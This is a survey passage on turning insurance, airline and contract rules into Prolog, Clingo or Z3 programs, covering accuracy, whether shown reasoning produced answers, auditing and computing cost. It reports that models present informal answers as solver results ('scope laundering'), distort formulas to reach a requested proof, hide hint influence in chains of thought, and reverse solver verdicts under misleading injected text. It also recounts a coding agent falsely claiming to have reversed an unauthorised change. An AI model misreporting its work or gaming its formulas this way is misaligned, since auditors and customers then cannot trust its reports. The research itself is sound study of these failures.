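As a middle course, an expert can prepare the vocabulary and let the model write the rules. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (Kant, Nabi and colleagues, 2025) compares this with two simpler methods on a short hospital insurance policy. The policy covers sickness and accidental injury, but not injuries from skydiving or from service in the military, police or fire service, and it excludes anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers wrote nine questions about whether the policy would pay.

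In the first method, the model read the policy and answered yes or no. In the second, the unguided method, it wrote the policy in Prolog and translated each question to match its own program. In the guided method, it received a list of the facts that any claim would contain, such as the reason for the hospital stay, and wrote rules that used only those facts.

| | Reads the policy | Unguided Prolog | Guided Prolog |
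|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 60% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81% | 63% | 73% |
| o1-preview (o1 in the guided test) | 88% | 89% | 100% |

Like GPT-4.1, GPT-4o did worse on the tax cases with a program it wrote unaided than when it worked from the text, and did best with expert help. Without guidance, models chose predicates that did not fit together. For example, one program compared a patient's age limit with the date of the claim. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes joined the exclusions with "and", so the policy excluded a claim only if the claimant was both a firefighter and over 80.

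The test had only nine questions, so each is worth 11 percentage points. GPT-4o scored 78% because it missed the same two questions every time. The prompt for the first method also forbade explanations, which probably lowered the scores of models that need to write out their reasoning. Many of the unguided programs failed to run, and the researchers worked out by hand what those programs implied, so an automatic system would have scored lower. The guided test used ready-made Prolog versions of the questions, so it measured how well models encode rules but not how well they extract facts.

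Guidance was not enough for harder contracts. Kant and colleagues also had the models encode two sections on fertility treatment from a Stanford student health plan, and tested the programs on 20 claims:

| | Reproductive technology | Infertility |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72% | 47% |
| o3-mini | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 37% |

For example, one clause requires patients aged 39 or older to have a hormone test from the past six months. The latest result must be below a limit, and for patients aged 40 or older, so must every earlier result since they turned 40. GPT-4o encoded the change at 40 but left out the six-month requirement. Its program ran and gave sensible answers for most patients, so only a claim from a patient aged 39 or older with a test more than six months old would have revealed the mistake. o1 encoded both age rules.

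### Objective and subjective rules

Objective rules such as tax brackets, baggage fees and age limits are hard to apply because they involve many steps, which a solver handles well once someone has encoded the rules correctly.

The program made no consistent difference on Nair and colleagues' workplace policy, where the difficulty is judging whether a message describes a violation. In one case, Granite treated an internal reminder of the rule against vaping before meetings as evidence of substance use on duty. Clingo then correctly derived from this false fact that the message was unsafe.

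One of the two questions that GPT-4o got wrong about the hospital policy also required judgement. A man punches himself in the face to show off for his friends and ends up in hospital, and the policy covers "accidental injury". According to Kant and colleagues, the policy doesn't pay. o1-preview gave the wrong answer nine times out of ten, whether it read the policy or wrote its own Prolog program. In the guided test, all of o1's programs answered correctly, but the question was given as Prolog facts, so the model probably no longer had to judge whether the injury was an accident.

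The immigration appeals in DeonticBench show what happens when a program has to encode such a judgement. In one, a company had posted a bond as a guarantee that a foreign national would appear when the authorities asked. The person did not appear, and the company appealed against losing its money. It loses the bond only if the violation was "substantial", which depends on the extent of the violation, whether it was intentional, whether the company acted in good faith and whether it took steps to comply. The benchmark's reference program settles the first of these with one line:

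```
extent_of_violation_significant :- bonded_foreign_national_not_produced.
```

Under this rule, any failure to appear is significant, so there is nothing to weigh. The company had also argued that the notice for the hearing was defective, and another line in the program states that this is no defence. The program correctly returns "Dismissed", but those lines already contain the decision on the appeal. OpenAI's o3 generated the reference programs, and Dou and colleagues kept one only if its answer matched the official decision, so a program that simply contains the decision passes.

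Even a yes/no question about an ordinary statute can leave room for disagreement. One housing question asks whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court, and the answer key has yes. The statute lists the district court first, and one provision lets cases start in municipal court where no district court operates, so a careful lawyer might well answer no. Such disagreements could help explain why GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 scored below 20 on housing law, far worse than guessing, when they answered from the text.

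Most real policies contain both kinds of rule. The hospital insurer can encode its age limit of 80 once and apply it to every claim, but someone still has to decide for each claim whether an injury was an accident.

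## Whether the reasoning shown produced the answer

An insurer that refuses a claim because the injury was not an accident owes the patient a reason, and so does an airline that charges a gold member $140 for a bag. An auditor can ask whether the reason justifies the decision and whether it produced the decision. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* when it caused the answer it accompanies.

### Reasons that justify and reasons that cause

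Suppose a model charges a traveller $140 because a note elsewhere in its prompt mentions that amount, and then writes out a sound argument for the fee from rules 3, 1 and 4. The fee is correct, but the airline can't tell from the argument what the model will charge the next traveller, whose prompt has no such note.

Human judges' written reasons can also leave out what influenced their decisions. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided an appeal in a war crimes case. Some judges read about a remorseful defendant and others about one who mocked the court, a difference with no legal relevance. When precedent supported the conviction, about 40% of the judges upheld it if the defendant was remorseful, and all of them upheld it if he had mocked the court. Their written reasons never mentioned sympathy. Each opinion might pass review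 on its own, and the influence is visible only when the decisions are compared. Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o 100 times, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to its decisions.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It argues that appropriate legal reasoning matters more than predicting the court's decision, because courts depend on such reasoning for their legitimacy in a democracy.

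With translate-and-solve, the solver's derivation produces its result. Clingo returns $140 because the program contains the fact `basic_fare(traveller)`, and without that line it returns $100. A rule-based system can therefore show the real grounds for a decision. The software in *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) presents each conclusion with the legal sources of the rules that led to it. A derivation can still be a poor justification, as in the immigration appeal whose program already contained the decision.

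### Evidence about chains of thought

Some unfaithful reasoning can be seen without any special test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites experiments in which leading models answered "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". At least one of those answers must have been decided by something other than a comparison of X and Y, whatever reasons the model gave.

Most studies plant a possible cause of the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) gave 11 models hard multiple-choice science questions that each model could usually answer, and added a hint towards a wrong option. Simple hints put the wrong answer in a tag beside the question, and complex hints gave a calculation that led to it. Another model then checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

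All 11 models chose an option more often when a simple hint pointed to it, and many of their chains of thought didn't mention the hint. After subtracting how often each model chose that option without a hint, the rate of following the hint without acknowledging it ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's rate was only 5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints often, but almost always acknowledged them.

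The likely explanation is that a model has to write out a calculation it can't do in a single step, so a reader can see it. A model may also ignore a complex hint because it can't work it out, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, a chain of thought should reveal more about a fee that takes several calculations than about a judgement such as whether an injury was accidental, which a model can make without writing anything.

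Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the steps themselves. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. In the baggage case, this would be like changing the weight to 42.9 pounds and seeing whether the surcharge disappears. The results are for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model:

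| | Ignored the wrong step | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between the first two columns depends heavily on how the researchers instructed the model that sorted the replies. The last column is more reliable because two people who labelled 500 replies agreed every time on which ones belonged there.

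The written steps had little influence on the answer when problems were easy for the model, and more influence as problems got harder. When the planted error was a changed number, the model followed it in about 4% of the school problems and 64.5% of a harder set of arithmetic problems. Jia and Mu tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. More problems are easy for a larger model, so its written steps may matter less on the same problems. A reader can't tell from the text whether a problem was easy for the model.

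It is easier to test whether the steps justify the answer. Hu, Yang and colleagues (*LogicTrack*, 2026) had a model translate each step of a chain of thought into formulas, including any background knowledge the step relied on, such as the fact that a father is a parent. A solver then checked whether the step's conclusion followed. Gemini 2.5 answered 99% of the PrOntoQA problems correctly, but 64% of its steps did not pass. GPT-5 nano answered all of them correctly, and 11% of its steps did not pass.

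An unverified step is not necessarily invalid, because the translation may have failed or left out some background. The share of verified steps can also change without a similar change in accuracy. When Hu and colleagues had Gemini redo doubtful steps on FOLIO, its unverified steps fell from 76% to 28%, while its accuracy went from 79% to 78%. *LogicGraph* (2026) also describes models that reach correct answers by skipping steps the argument needs.

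### Contract clauses under strict entailment

Translate-and-solve can show the reasoning that produced an answer only if the solver computes that answer. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang and colleagues compared a model that reads a contract clause and answers directly, a model that writes formulas and works out the answer itself (the model-as-solver design), and a model that writes formulas from which Z3 computes the answer.

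Wang and colleagues used clauses from real confidentiality agreements, each paired with a statement that the clause might support, contradict or leave open. The original labels reflected how people interpret contracts. They relabelled the examples under *strict entailment*, which requires that the statement cannot be false if the clause is true. If a judgement needed an unstated assumption, they labelled the example *neutral*, meaning that the clause leaves the statement open.

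One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement that the recipient may use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement is now labeled neutral, because the parties might have set the purpose in an email. Another clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed or recorded". The statement that this may include verbally conveyed information is also labeled neutral, because the clause doesn't identify speech as a form of disclosure. Most lawyers would probably infer the second statement from its clause without hesitation.

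Of the 109 labels that changed, 89 became neutral. Those 89 are about a fifth of the examples, though the paper gives the total as 400 in one place and 500 in another. The standard was hard to apply, even for annotators trained in formal reasoning. Two of them agreed on 81% of the labels, and a logician settled the rest.

Wang and colleagues then added reworded statements that supplied a missing assumption, which brought the set to 610 examples. The table shows accuracy for the five models:

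| | Reads the clause and answers | Model as solver | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always giving the most common label would score 48%. Using the model itself as the solver beat using Z3 for all five models, but it beat plain reading for only three of them, and by a clear margin only for Claude. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that formal structure improves accuracy therefore rests mostly on Claude's results.

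Z3's scores also include programs that still didn't work after three rounds of repair, which made up 29% of Llama's programs and 24% of DeepSeek's. All of Claude's programs ran, so its results give the cleanest comparison. Claude still scored 8.5 points higher by working from the formulas itself than Z3 did by running them.

### Scope laundering

A model can outperform the solver on the same formulas because it doesn't have to follow them. It also has the text of the clause and can use the meanings of the English words in the predicate names, so it can reach an answer that the formulas don't support.

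In the model-as-solver condition, the prompt asked for the answer that running the solver would give, and the models answered without running anything. All five sometimes reported that a clause supported or contradicted a statement when Z3, given the formulas, returned neutral. Wang and colleagues call this *scope laundering*, because informal reasoning is presented as a formal result. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen, or 28.6% if Qwen's invalid programs are excluded. Asking for a solver's verdict may have encouraged this. The opposite failure, missing a correct definite answer that Z3 reached, was much rarer, at 0.7% to 4.4%.

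A model can report a correct answer as its program's result when the program didn't produce it. Suppose a model's baggage program doesn't link the cheapest fare to Basic, so Clingo returns $100. When asked for the program's result, the model might still write $140, the correct fee, because it can infer what the agent meant. An auditor who read the program alongside that answer would wrongly conclude that the program handles such travellers correctly. If the airline then ran the program without the model, it would undercharge all of them.

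Models also misreport their work on tasks other than logic. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a coding agent that repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised configuration change when it had not. Scope laundering is easier to detect than most such misreporting, because anyone can run the formulas and compare the result with the one the model reported.

### Supplying an assumption or answering "neutral"

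Reading the clause and running Z3 led to opposite kinds of error. In the table, *overreach* means a definite answer where the correct label was neutral, and *excess caution* means the reverse. Both are shares of the examples:

| | Reading: overreach | Reading: excess caution | Z3: overreach | Z3: excess caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.8% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.0% | 14.1% | 1.9% | 28.9% |
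| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.2% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.1% | 4.2% | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 8.2% | 15.2% | 32.7% |

Claude's Z3 figures need some care because the listed error types add up to 12% of the examples, while its accuracy implies an error rate of 25.5%. The direction is the same for all five models, and it matches LINC's tendency to answer Uncertain when a premise was missing.

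Which error is worse depends on how the answer is used. A company that relies on a wrong yes about whether it may keep copies of a partner's documents could breach the contract. A needless "neutral" takes up some of a lawyer's time, but a lawyer who has to confirm repeatedly that speech is a form of disclosure will soon start approving everything, including the case where the purpose of disclosure really was in an email.

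The scores can't settle whether ordinary interpretation counts as overreach, because they are based on strict labels that already treat it that way. Many of the answers marked as overreach would have been correct under the original labels, which allowed ordinary interpretation. A lawyer advising a client usually works to a standard closer to the original one, but a party whose opponent will dispute every word may need the strict one.

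Wang and colleagues propose using a solver to find the smallest set of assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer, then asking a lawyer about only those. For the clause on forms of disclosure, the only question would be whether speech counts as a form of disclosure. They have not tested the idea with lawyers. *A decision-support system applied to Law* describes a similar feature, which looks for information that would let the rules decide an undecided case. In the baggage case, the missing information would be whether the cheapest ticket is a Basic fare.

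This works only if the model hasn't already built an assumption into the formulas. Some of the assumptions the models wrote out had no basis in the contract. For a clause requiring a party to return all materials on request, a model added its own rules about permissions and about duties that outlast the agreement.

### Formulas that fit a preferred answer

An added assumption is more harmful if the model chose it to reach a particular answer. Kim and colleagues use the term *formalization gaming* for cases where an unfaithful formula allows a proof that a faithful one would not, whether or not the model intended this.

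One experiment tested whether pressure would lead GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to write unfaithful formulas. Each model received every problem twice, once with instructions to prove the conclusion true and once to prove it false. Faithful formulas allow at most one of these proofs unless the problem's premises contradict each other. In one version, the prompt also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

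On the 203 FOLIO problems, each model proved both the conclusion and its negation for only 7 to 11 problems in each version, and most of those problems had contradictory premises. After Kim and colleagues removed the faulty problems, 0 to 4 such cases remained. On a second set of 100 problems, the models proved both for 3 to 11, partly because of ambiguous questions and partly because of distorted formulas.

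The hint seemed to make distortion more common. Among proofs that led to a wrong definite answer, a judge model found unfaithful formulas in 35% of those written with the hint (17 cases) and 16% of those written without it (12 cases). A check of 50 of the judge's verdicts found that it had missed six errors.

When GPT-5 had to prove an already fixed translation, it probably added premises because earlier proof attempts had failed. On problems where it added a premise in some runs but not in others, it averaged 2.1 proof attempts in the runs with an addition and 1.3 in the rest. In one of these cases it added the conclusion as a premise and the proof passed, but GPT-5 still answered Uncertain, which suggests that the proof had not determined the answer.

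DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning was no more reliable as a guide to how it reached its answers. In the problem where it mistranslated "a design by Max", its chain of thought concluded Uncertain, but its final answer was True. The correct answer was False.

If the rules in a program are fixed before anyone knows the case, a model can't tailor them to reach a preferred answer, but it can still choose which facts to supply. A model whose training favours pleasing the customer could leave out the fact that the fare is Basic. Negation as failure treats a missing fact as false, so the program would then grant the free bag without containing any false statement.

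### Misreported results

After the solver finishes, many systems have a model turn the result into a reply, as Logic-LM can. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, point out that earlier work on such systems took this last step for granted. They isolated it by giving models verdicts that were certain to be correct. Each problem was to determine whether any combination of values could make a small logical formula true. Z3 decided each one, and a separate program confirmed the result. The model then had to restate the verdict and give the conclusion.

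Five openly available models with 8 to 20 billion parameters did this almost perfectly under normal conditions. The only errors were four reversed conclusions in 240 replies, all by Llama 3.1 8B.

But when the material around the verdict contained misleading text, as a customer's message or a retrieved document might, the models reversed the correct conclusion in 61% of replies. In more than half of these, the model restated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so software that checked only the restated verdict would have missed the error. A warning in the prompt not to trust such text lowered the rate to 14%, but misleading text written with the warning in mind raised it again. Huang and Deng did not test the largest commercial models, which may resist better.

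Their remedy is to print the conclusion directly from the solver's result, without using the model. An airline can do this easily by having its software insert Clingo's 140 into a fixed sentence. If a model wrote a longer explanation of why the fee applies, that explanation would still need checking against the derivation.

### Which links an auditor can check

| Link | How to check it | Who can do it |
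|---|---|---|
| Policy to formal rules | Work out the correct result for test cases and compare | Someone who knows the policy, with a programmer's help |
| Case to facts | Compare the list of facts with the case file | The agent or the customer |
| Facts and rules to result | Run the program again | Anyone with the solver |
| Result to reply | Compare the two | Software |
| Written steps to each other (rules in the prompt) | Read them against the policy | Someone who knows the policy |
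| Written steps to answer (rules in the prompt) | Change the case or the prompt and ask again | Anyone who can query the model many times |

The baggage traveller could check three facts: they are a gold member, their fare is Basic, and their bag weighs 52.9 pounds. If one is wrong, the airline can correct it and rerun the program, which computes the fee from the corrected fact. Checking that the formal rules match the policy is harder, because few people know both the policy and the formal language.

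With rules in the prompt, a reader who knows the policy can check the justification without formal training, which may be all a passenger disputing one fee needs. The last row of the table is different, because repeated queries show what tends to influence a model but can't establish what produced a particular answer. A model's developer can go further by planting altered steps, as Jia and Mu did, but an airline that rents the model may not have that access.

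The model-as-solver design produces formulas that an auditor can run, unlike plain-text reasoning. Running them requires the solver that the design was meant to avoid. If the solver's result differs from the model's answer, the auditor still has to find out whether the formulas misstate the contract or the model misinterpreted it.

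## Computing cost and dependence on outside software

An airline that wants fee calculations its auditors can rerun has to install and maintain a solver and pay for the program the solver runs. In return, it may pay for much less model-generated text per question. Whether this is worthwhile depends largely on how many questions arrive before the rules change.

### One-time costs and costs per question

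Companies that offer language models usually charge by the token, and several times more for tokens a model writes than for tokens it reads. The three ways of applying a policy spread these charges differently:

| | Rules in the prompt | New program for each question | Fixed rule program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time work | Write and test the prompt | Write the translation prompt and examples | Encode, review and test the rules |
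| Input per question | Policy and question | Policy, question and often a guide to the formal language | Question and a list of facts to look for |
| Output per question | Chain of thought and answer | A whole program | The facts |
| Repair calls | None | One or more when a program fails | Few, for facts in the wrong format |
| Solver time | None | Yes | Yes |

Writing a new program for each question is the hardest approach to justify in terms of computing, because the model reads everything a prompted model would read and also writes a program. The guide to the formal language can be the largest part of the input. Ishay and Lee first gave their models a 22,000-token summary of Clingo's manual, then cut it to 2,600 tokens. Average accuracy on four sets of problems rose from 70.0% to 73.1% with the shorter summary.

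Repairing a program adds calls to the model. In the same experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised its programs an average of 0.45 times per problem, compared with 5.43 times for DeepSeek V3. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per question.

### When a fixed program pays for itself

Nair and colleagues counted tokens for the four policies they had turned into Clingo programs. The prompted models received the policy without a worked example. Each cell shows the average input, output and total per question:

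| | Policy in the prompt | Fixed program | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 11,620 / 63 / 11,684 | 895 / 280 / 1,175 | 10,509 |
| Tax | 9,788 / 28 / 9,816 | 3,537 / 606 / 4,143 | 5,673 |
| Basketball | 21,793 / 53 / 21,846 | 2,262 / 617 / 2,879 | 18,967 |
| Workplace | 468 / 34 / 502 | 904 / 71 / 975 | −473 |

The airline program uses about a tenth as many tokens as a prompt that states the rules, because the model that extracts the facts isn't given the fee tables. The program for the workplace rules uses almost twice as many tokens as the prompt, because the policy is so short that the instructions for extracting facts are longer than the policy and the question together.

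These counts leave out the cost of encoding the rules. The number of questions needed to recover it is:

```
break-even = encoding cost / (cost per question with the prompt - cost per question with the program)
```

Nair and colleagues don't report how many tokens the encoding used. An encoding of 500,000 tokens would let a model read the airline policy more than 40 times while writing and testing the program. The airline program saves 10,509 tokens per question, so it would make up for that encoding after 48 questions. Under the same assumption, the basketball program would need 27 questions and the tax program 89. The workplace program would never make up for its encoding, because it adds 473 tokens to every question.

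The formula assumes that both designs are equally accurate, but they weren't. The airline program was far more accurate than the prompted models. The tax program was wrong on most questions, so it would not be a useful replacement for them even if it took less computing.

### The same calculation in dollars

The program design uses about a tenth as many tokens per question, but it saves proportionally less money because it writes more output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. At assumed prices of $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, a question with the airline policy in the prompt costs $0.01194 ($0.01162 for input and $0.00032 for output). With the program, it costs $0.00230 ($0.00090 for input and $0.00140 for output), about a fifth as much.

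Many companies also give a discount on *cached* input, which is text at the start of a prompt that they have processed recently and can reuse. A baggage policy is well suited to caching because it is the same for every customer. If caching cuts the price of all input to a tenth, the prompted design costs $1.48 per thousand questions and the program $1.49, so the program no longer saves money. The customer's question is new each time and would be charged at full price, but this adds the same amount to both designs because both include the question in their input.

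The prompted design looks this cheap only because its replies were so short. If a model instead wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the costs per thousand airline questions would be:

| | Policy in the prompt, short reply | Policy in the prompt, 2,000-token reply | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price for input | $11.94 | $21.62 | $2.30 |
| All input cached | $1.48 | $11.16 | $1.49 |

With long reasoning, the program costs about a ninth as much at full price and still less than a seventh as much with caching. Caching doesn't reduce the cost of output, which now makes up most of the bill. But a reasoning model might also write at length while extracting the facts, which would cancel much of the advantage.

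Human review can cost far more than the computing. If all 500,000 encoding tokens were output tokens, they would cost $2.50, which the airline would recover after 260 questions at full price. A $500 review by a specialist would take about 52,000 questions to recover. With cached input and short replies, the airline would never recover it and would need another reason to want a program, such as accuracy or an audit trail.

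### How long a prompted model has to reason

The 2,000 tokens are an assumption, and the right figure depends on the problem. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model of how language models pass information along to prove that, for three simple tasks, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. One of the tasks is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, as an airline must do to find the cities a passenger can reach by connecting flights. In experiments, the number of tokens that leading reasoning models wrote was roughly proportional to the size of the input, and the models failed when they had to reason more briefly.

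On short problems, the cost comparison can go either way. Mensfelt and colleagues recorded tokens and time on their 400 problems of two to five steps. All four systems below answered at least 99.8% correctly. The cost column applies the assumed prices to all of them, although the companies' real prices differ:

| | Input / output tokens | Cost per 1,000 questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
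| Claude Sonnet 4.6, extended reasoning | 717 / 240 | $1.92 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing Prolog | 1,003 / 423 | $3.12 | 5.1 |
| o4-mini, reasoning | 652 / 896 | $5.13 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4.1, writing Prolog | 881 / 308 | $2.42 | 4.2 |

For Claude, which reasoned briefly, writing Prolog cost more than reasoning directly. GPT-4.1 with Prolog cost less than half as much as OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasoned at length. As arguments grew from two steps to five, token use rose from 1,296 to 1,835 for o4-mini and from 1,075 to 1,303 for GPT-4.1 with Prolog.

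On problems that require a lot of search, a prompted model can use as many tokens as a model with a solver and still solve none of them. Ishay and Lee gave Gemini 2.5 Pro logic puzzles with a 12-by-12 grid. It used about 25,000 tokens per puzzle with or without the solver Clingo, but solved all of the puzzles with Clingo and none without it. The models working alone wrote the most on 8-by-8 puzzles and less on larger ones, perhaps because they stopped searching early.

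He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, similarly found that a solver helped only when the text left little unstated and the problem involved a large search. GPT-4o did better without one on deductions of a few steps. Most baggage questions take only a few steps, so they don't necessarily require long reasoning, and the case for using a solver on them depends more on the length of the policy than on the difficulty of the inference.

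### Small models on a laptop

Someone who runs a model on their own computer pays no fee per token but notices the waiting time. In *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, Ramírez and Alvarez (2026) tested this on a MacBook Pro with 18 gigabytes of memory. The problems were to put three, five or seven things in order using clues such as which is newest or which finished second.

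In their system, the model translates the clues into constraints and quotes the passage behind each one. Fixed software then checks the constraints against the quotations and corrects certain mistakes, such as a reversed pair of items. Finally, a simple solver tries every possible order. They compared this with asking for the answer directly and with a majority vote over five answers. These are the results for Qwen3 4B on 120 problems:

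| | Correct | Model calls | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 31.7% | 1 | 259 | 3.6 |
| Majority of five answers | 28.3% | 5 | 619 | 16.5 |
| Translation, no corrections | 27.5% | 1 | 703 | 11.6 |
| Translation with corrections | 93.3% | 1 | 703 | 11.3 |

The full system took a third less time than the vote but used 14% more tokens, because one set of constraints is longer than five short answers. Nearly all its gain in accuracy came from the correction software, which Ramírez and Alvarez wrote for this type of problem. Their figures don't include the time spent programming it, which is needed only once.

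The competing methods were also limited to 128 tokens per reply, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A longer limit might have made them more accurate but slower.

Results for other models and problems were mixed. On problems with rules about groups, such as "all data tasks come before all model tasks", Qwen was right 85% of the time when it answered directly and 82% with the solver system. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini fell from 18% to 4% because it could hardly write the constraints. Google's Gemma 3n improved only from 35% to 37.5% on the problems in the table.

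Ramírez and Alvarez reasonably conclude from this that their system saves resources only when translating, checking, solving and repairing together use less than generating the model text they replace. There is nothing to replace if a model already gives the right answer in one short reply.

### Turning a model's reasoning into a reusable solver

A fixed rule program saves money by reusing the rules. Naik, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *REACOMP*, also reuse the solving method. They gave a coding agent about 100 problems of one type, with records of GPT-OSS 120B's successful and failed attempts at them. The agent used these to write an ordinary Python program that solves problems of that type without calling a model.

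One type was to find a sequence of text replacements that turns given inputs into given outputs. The table shows results on 1,216 hard problems that need up to 20 replacements. Costs use public prices and include building the solvers:

| | Solved | Tokens used on the problems | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, up to 32 attempts each | 68.4% | 332 million | $57.83 |
| Coding agent working on each problem | 24.9% | 1,047 million | about $224 |
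| One reusable solver | 74.7% | 0 | $0.85 |
| Seven reusable solvers together | 84.7% | 0 | $7.11 |
| Seven solvers, then GPT-OSS for the rest | 85.8% | 72 million | $19.89 |

Combining the solvers with GPT-OSS used 78% fewer tokens than GPT-OSS alone. Building a solver cost between $0.30 and $4.01 across all experiments. GPT-OSS cost about 4.8 cents per hard problem, so the solver that cost $0.85 to build recovered that cost after 18 problems. However, it was the best of three built from the same 100 records, and all three together cost $2.74, which takes 58 problems to recover. The other two solved 58.9% and 51.8% of the hard problems, so anyone who builds only one solver could easily get a poor one.

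The solvers finished more than a thousand problems in under five minutes, while GPT-OSS took about two days with eight running in parallel.

On another problem set, the system had to find a Prolog rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. Adding a solver built by Claude Code raised the share of problems solved from 79.6% to 86.6% and lowered the cost from $17.43 to $14.91.

Each of these problems comes with examples, so software can test any proposed answer, and the system turns to GPT-OSS only when its solvers have failed that test. An airline applying its fee policy can check its program on past cases, but it has no such test for a new traveller's fee, so it can't tell if the program gets that fee wrong.

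The agents' token use is a rough guide to how many tokens encoding might take. Building one solver with Qwen took between 1.7 and 7.8 million tokens. If encoding the airline policy took 5 million tokens instead of 500,000, the system would save that many after 476 questions, which is still very few for an airline.

### Solver time

The solver usually takes almost no time compared with the model. In Ramírez and Alvarez's tests, it needed 1 to 3 milliseconds per problem, while the model took about 11 seconds. In the system described in *SymbolLKG* (2026), which turns text into a graph of logical relations before writing solver code, calls to the model took more than 99% of the total time. Ishay and Lee report an average runtime of 2.3 seconds on much harder puzzles. That is probably Clingo's time alone, since a model needs far longer to write thousands of tokens.

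Starting the solver can take longer than running it. Naik and colleagues' software restarted SWI-Prolog to test each candidate rule, which took about 300 milliseconds per test. That delay would not matter when calculating one baggage fee, but their hard train problems can have hundreds of thousands of candidate rules. Testing 100,000 of them this way would take more than eight hours, so they told the coding agent to rule out most candidates in Python first.

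With up to 20 replacements, the text-replacement problems have about 10²⁰⁶ possible sequences, far more than any computer could try. The reusable solvers compare the inputs with the outputs to find likely replacements and test only hundreds or thousands of candidates. The number of combinations can also grow too large during grounding in Clingo, as with the rule about employees who share a manager.

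Most policy questions avoid this because they concern one customer. Nair and colleagues ground their programs separately for each question and say that the solver adds no delay beyond the model call, though they give no timings. Even on large grid puzzles and unusual Sudokus, Ishay and Lee found that exceeding the 80-second limit accounted for only 9 of the 258 programs that were still faulty after revision.

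### Installing and maintaining a solver

Stating rules in the prompt requires one outside service, the model. Translate-and-solve also requires a solver, code that converts the model's output into the solver's input, and code that reads the result. A change to any of these parts can break another.

Some published systems are already hard to run. *Prove What You Can* (2026) reran the public code of Logic-LM, which is three years old, and needed two separate solvers, Prover9 for some problems and Pyke for others. Recent models probably reason better than the older ones, but they often answered the problem directly or added explanations instead of writing only the formulas. The old code could not read this output, so the prompts needed stricter formatting instructions.

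The solvers can be old too. The papers Lam and colleagues cite for Prover9 and Pyke date from 2005 and 2008. Beiser and colleagues had to write a new implementation for Pyke and adapt existing code for first-order logic before they could run their comparison. An organisation starting now would do better with Clingo, SWI-Prolog or Z3, all used in recent studies.

Even a well-maintained solver can be missing or out of date. *Vx* (2026) describes a programming language whose compiler, the software that prepares a program to run, uses Z3 to prove conditions that the programmer has written. A given version of Z3 gives the same answers each time, but the language doesn't specify which version to use, so an update could change which programs pass. If Z3 isn't installed, every such check fails. An airline that uses a solver to calculate fees should record the solver's version with each fee, because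 an auditor who reruns the program years later with a different version may get a different result.

Mensfelt and colleagues developed PrologMCP to reduce the work of connecting a model to a solver. It makes SWI-Prolog available through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to use outside tools. Any agent that supports the standard can load a program, run queries and receive error messages in a fixed format. PrologMCP doesn't yet support any other Prolog system.

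### Time limits and unsafe programs

A program that never finishes would keep a customer waiting forever, so the surrounding software needs to be able to stop it. Of Mensfelt and colleagues' 400 problems, 15 would run forever under Prolog's ordinary treatment of negation. PrologMCP stops a query after 30 seconds by default and also limits search depth. It reports when a query reaches either limit, so the model can retry with a larger one.

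The software also has to distinguish such failures from real answers. Z3 returns "unknown" when it stops without an answer, and *Sequent-Prover* (2026) also lists an error message for input that Z3 can't read. If the software treats either as a finding that the contract leaves the matter open, a lawyer will mistake a technical failure for a legal conclusion.

A limit in seconds can also make the customer's answer depend on the time of day, because the same program may finish on a fast computer but fail on a busy one. The Vx compiler instead limits the resources Z3 may use, which helps keep its answers repeatable.

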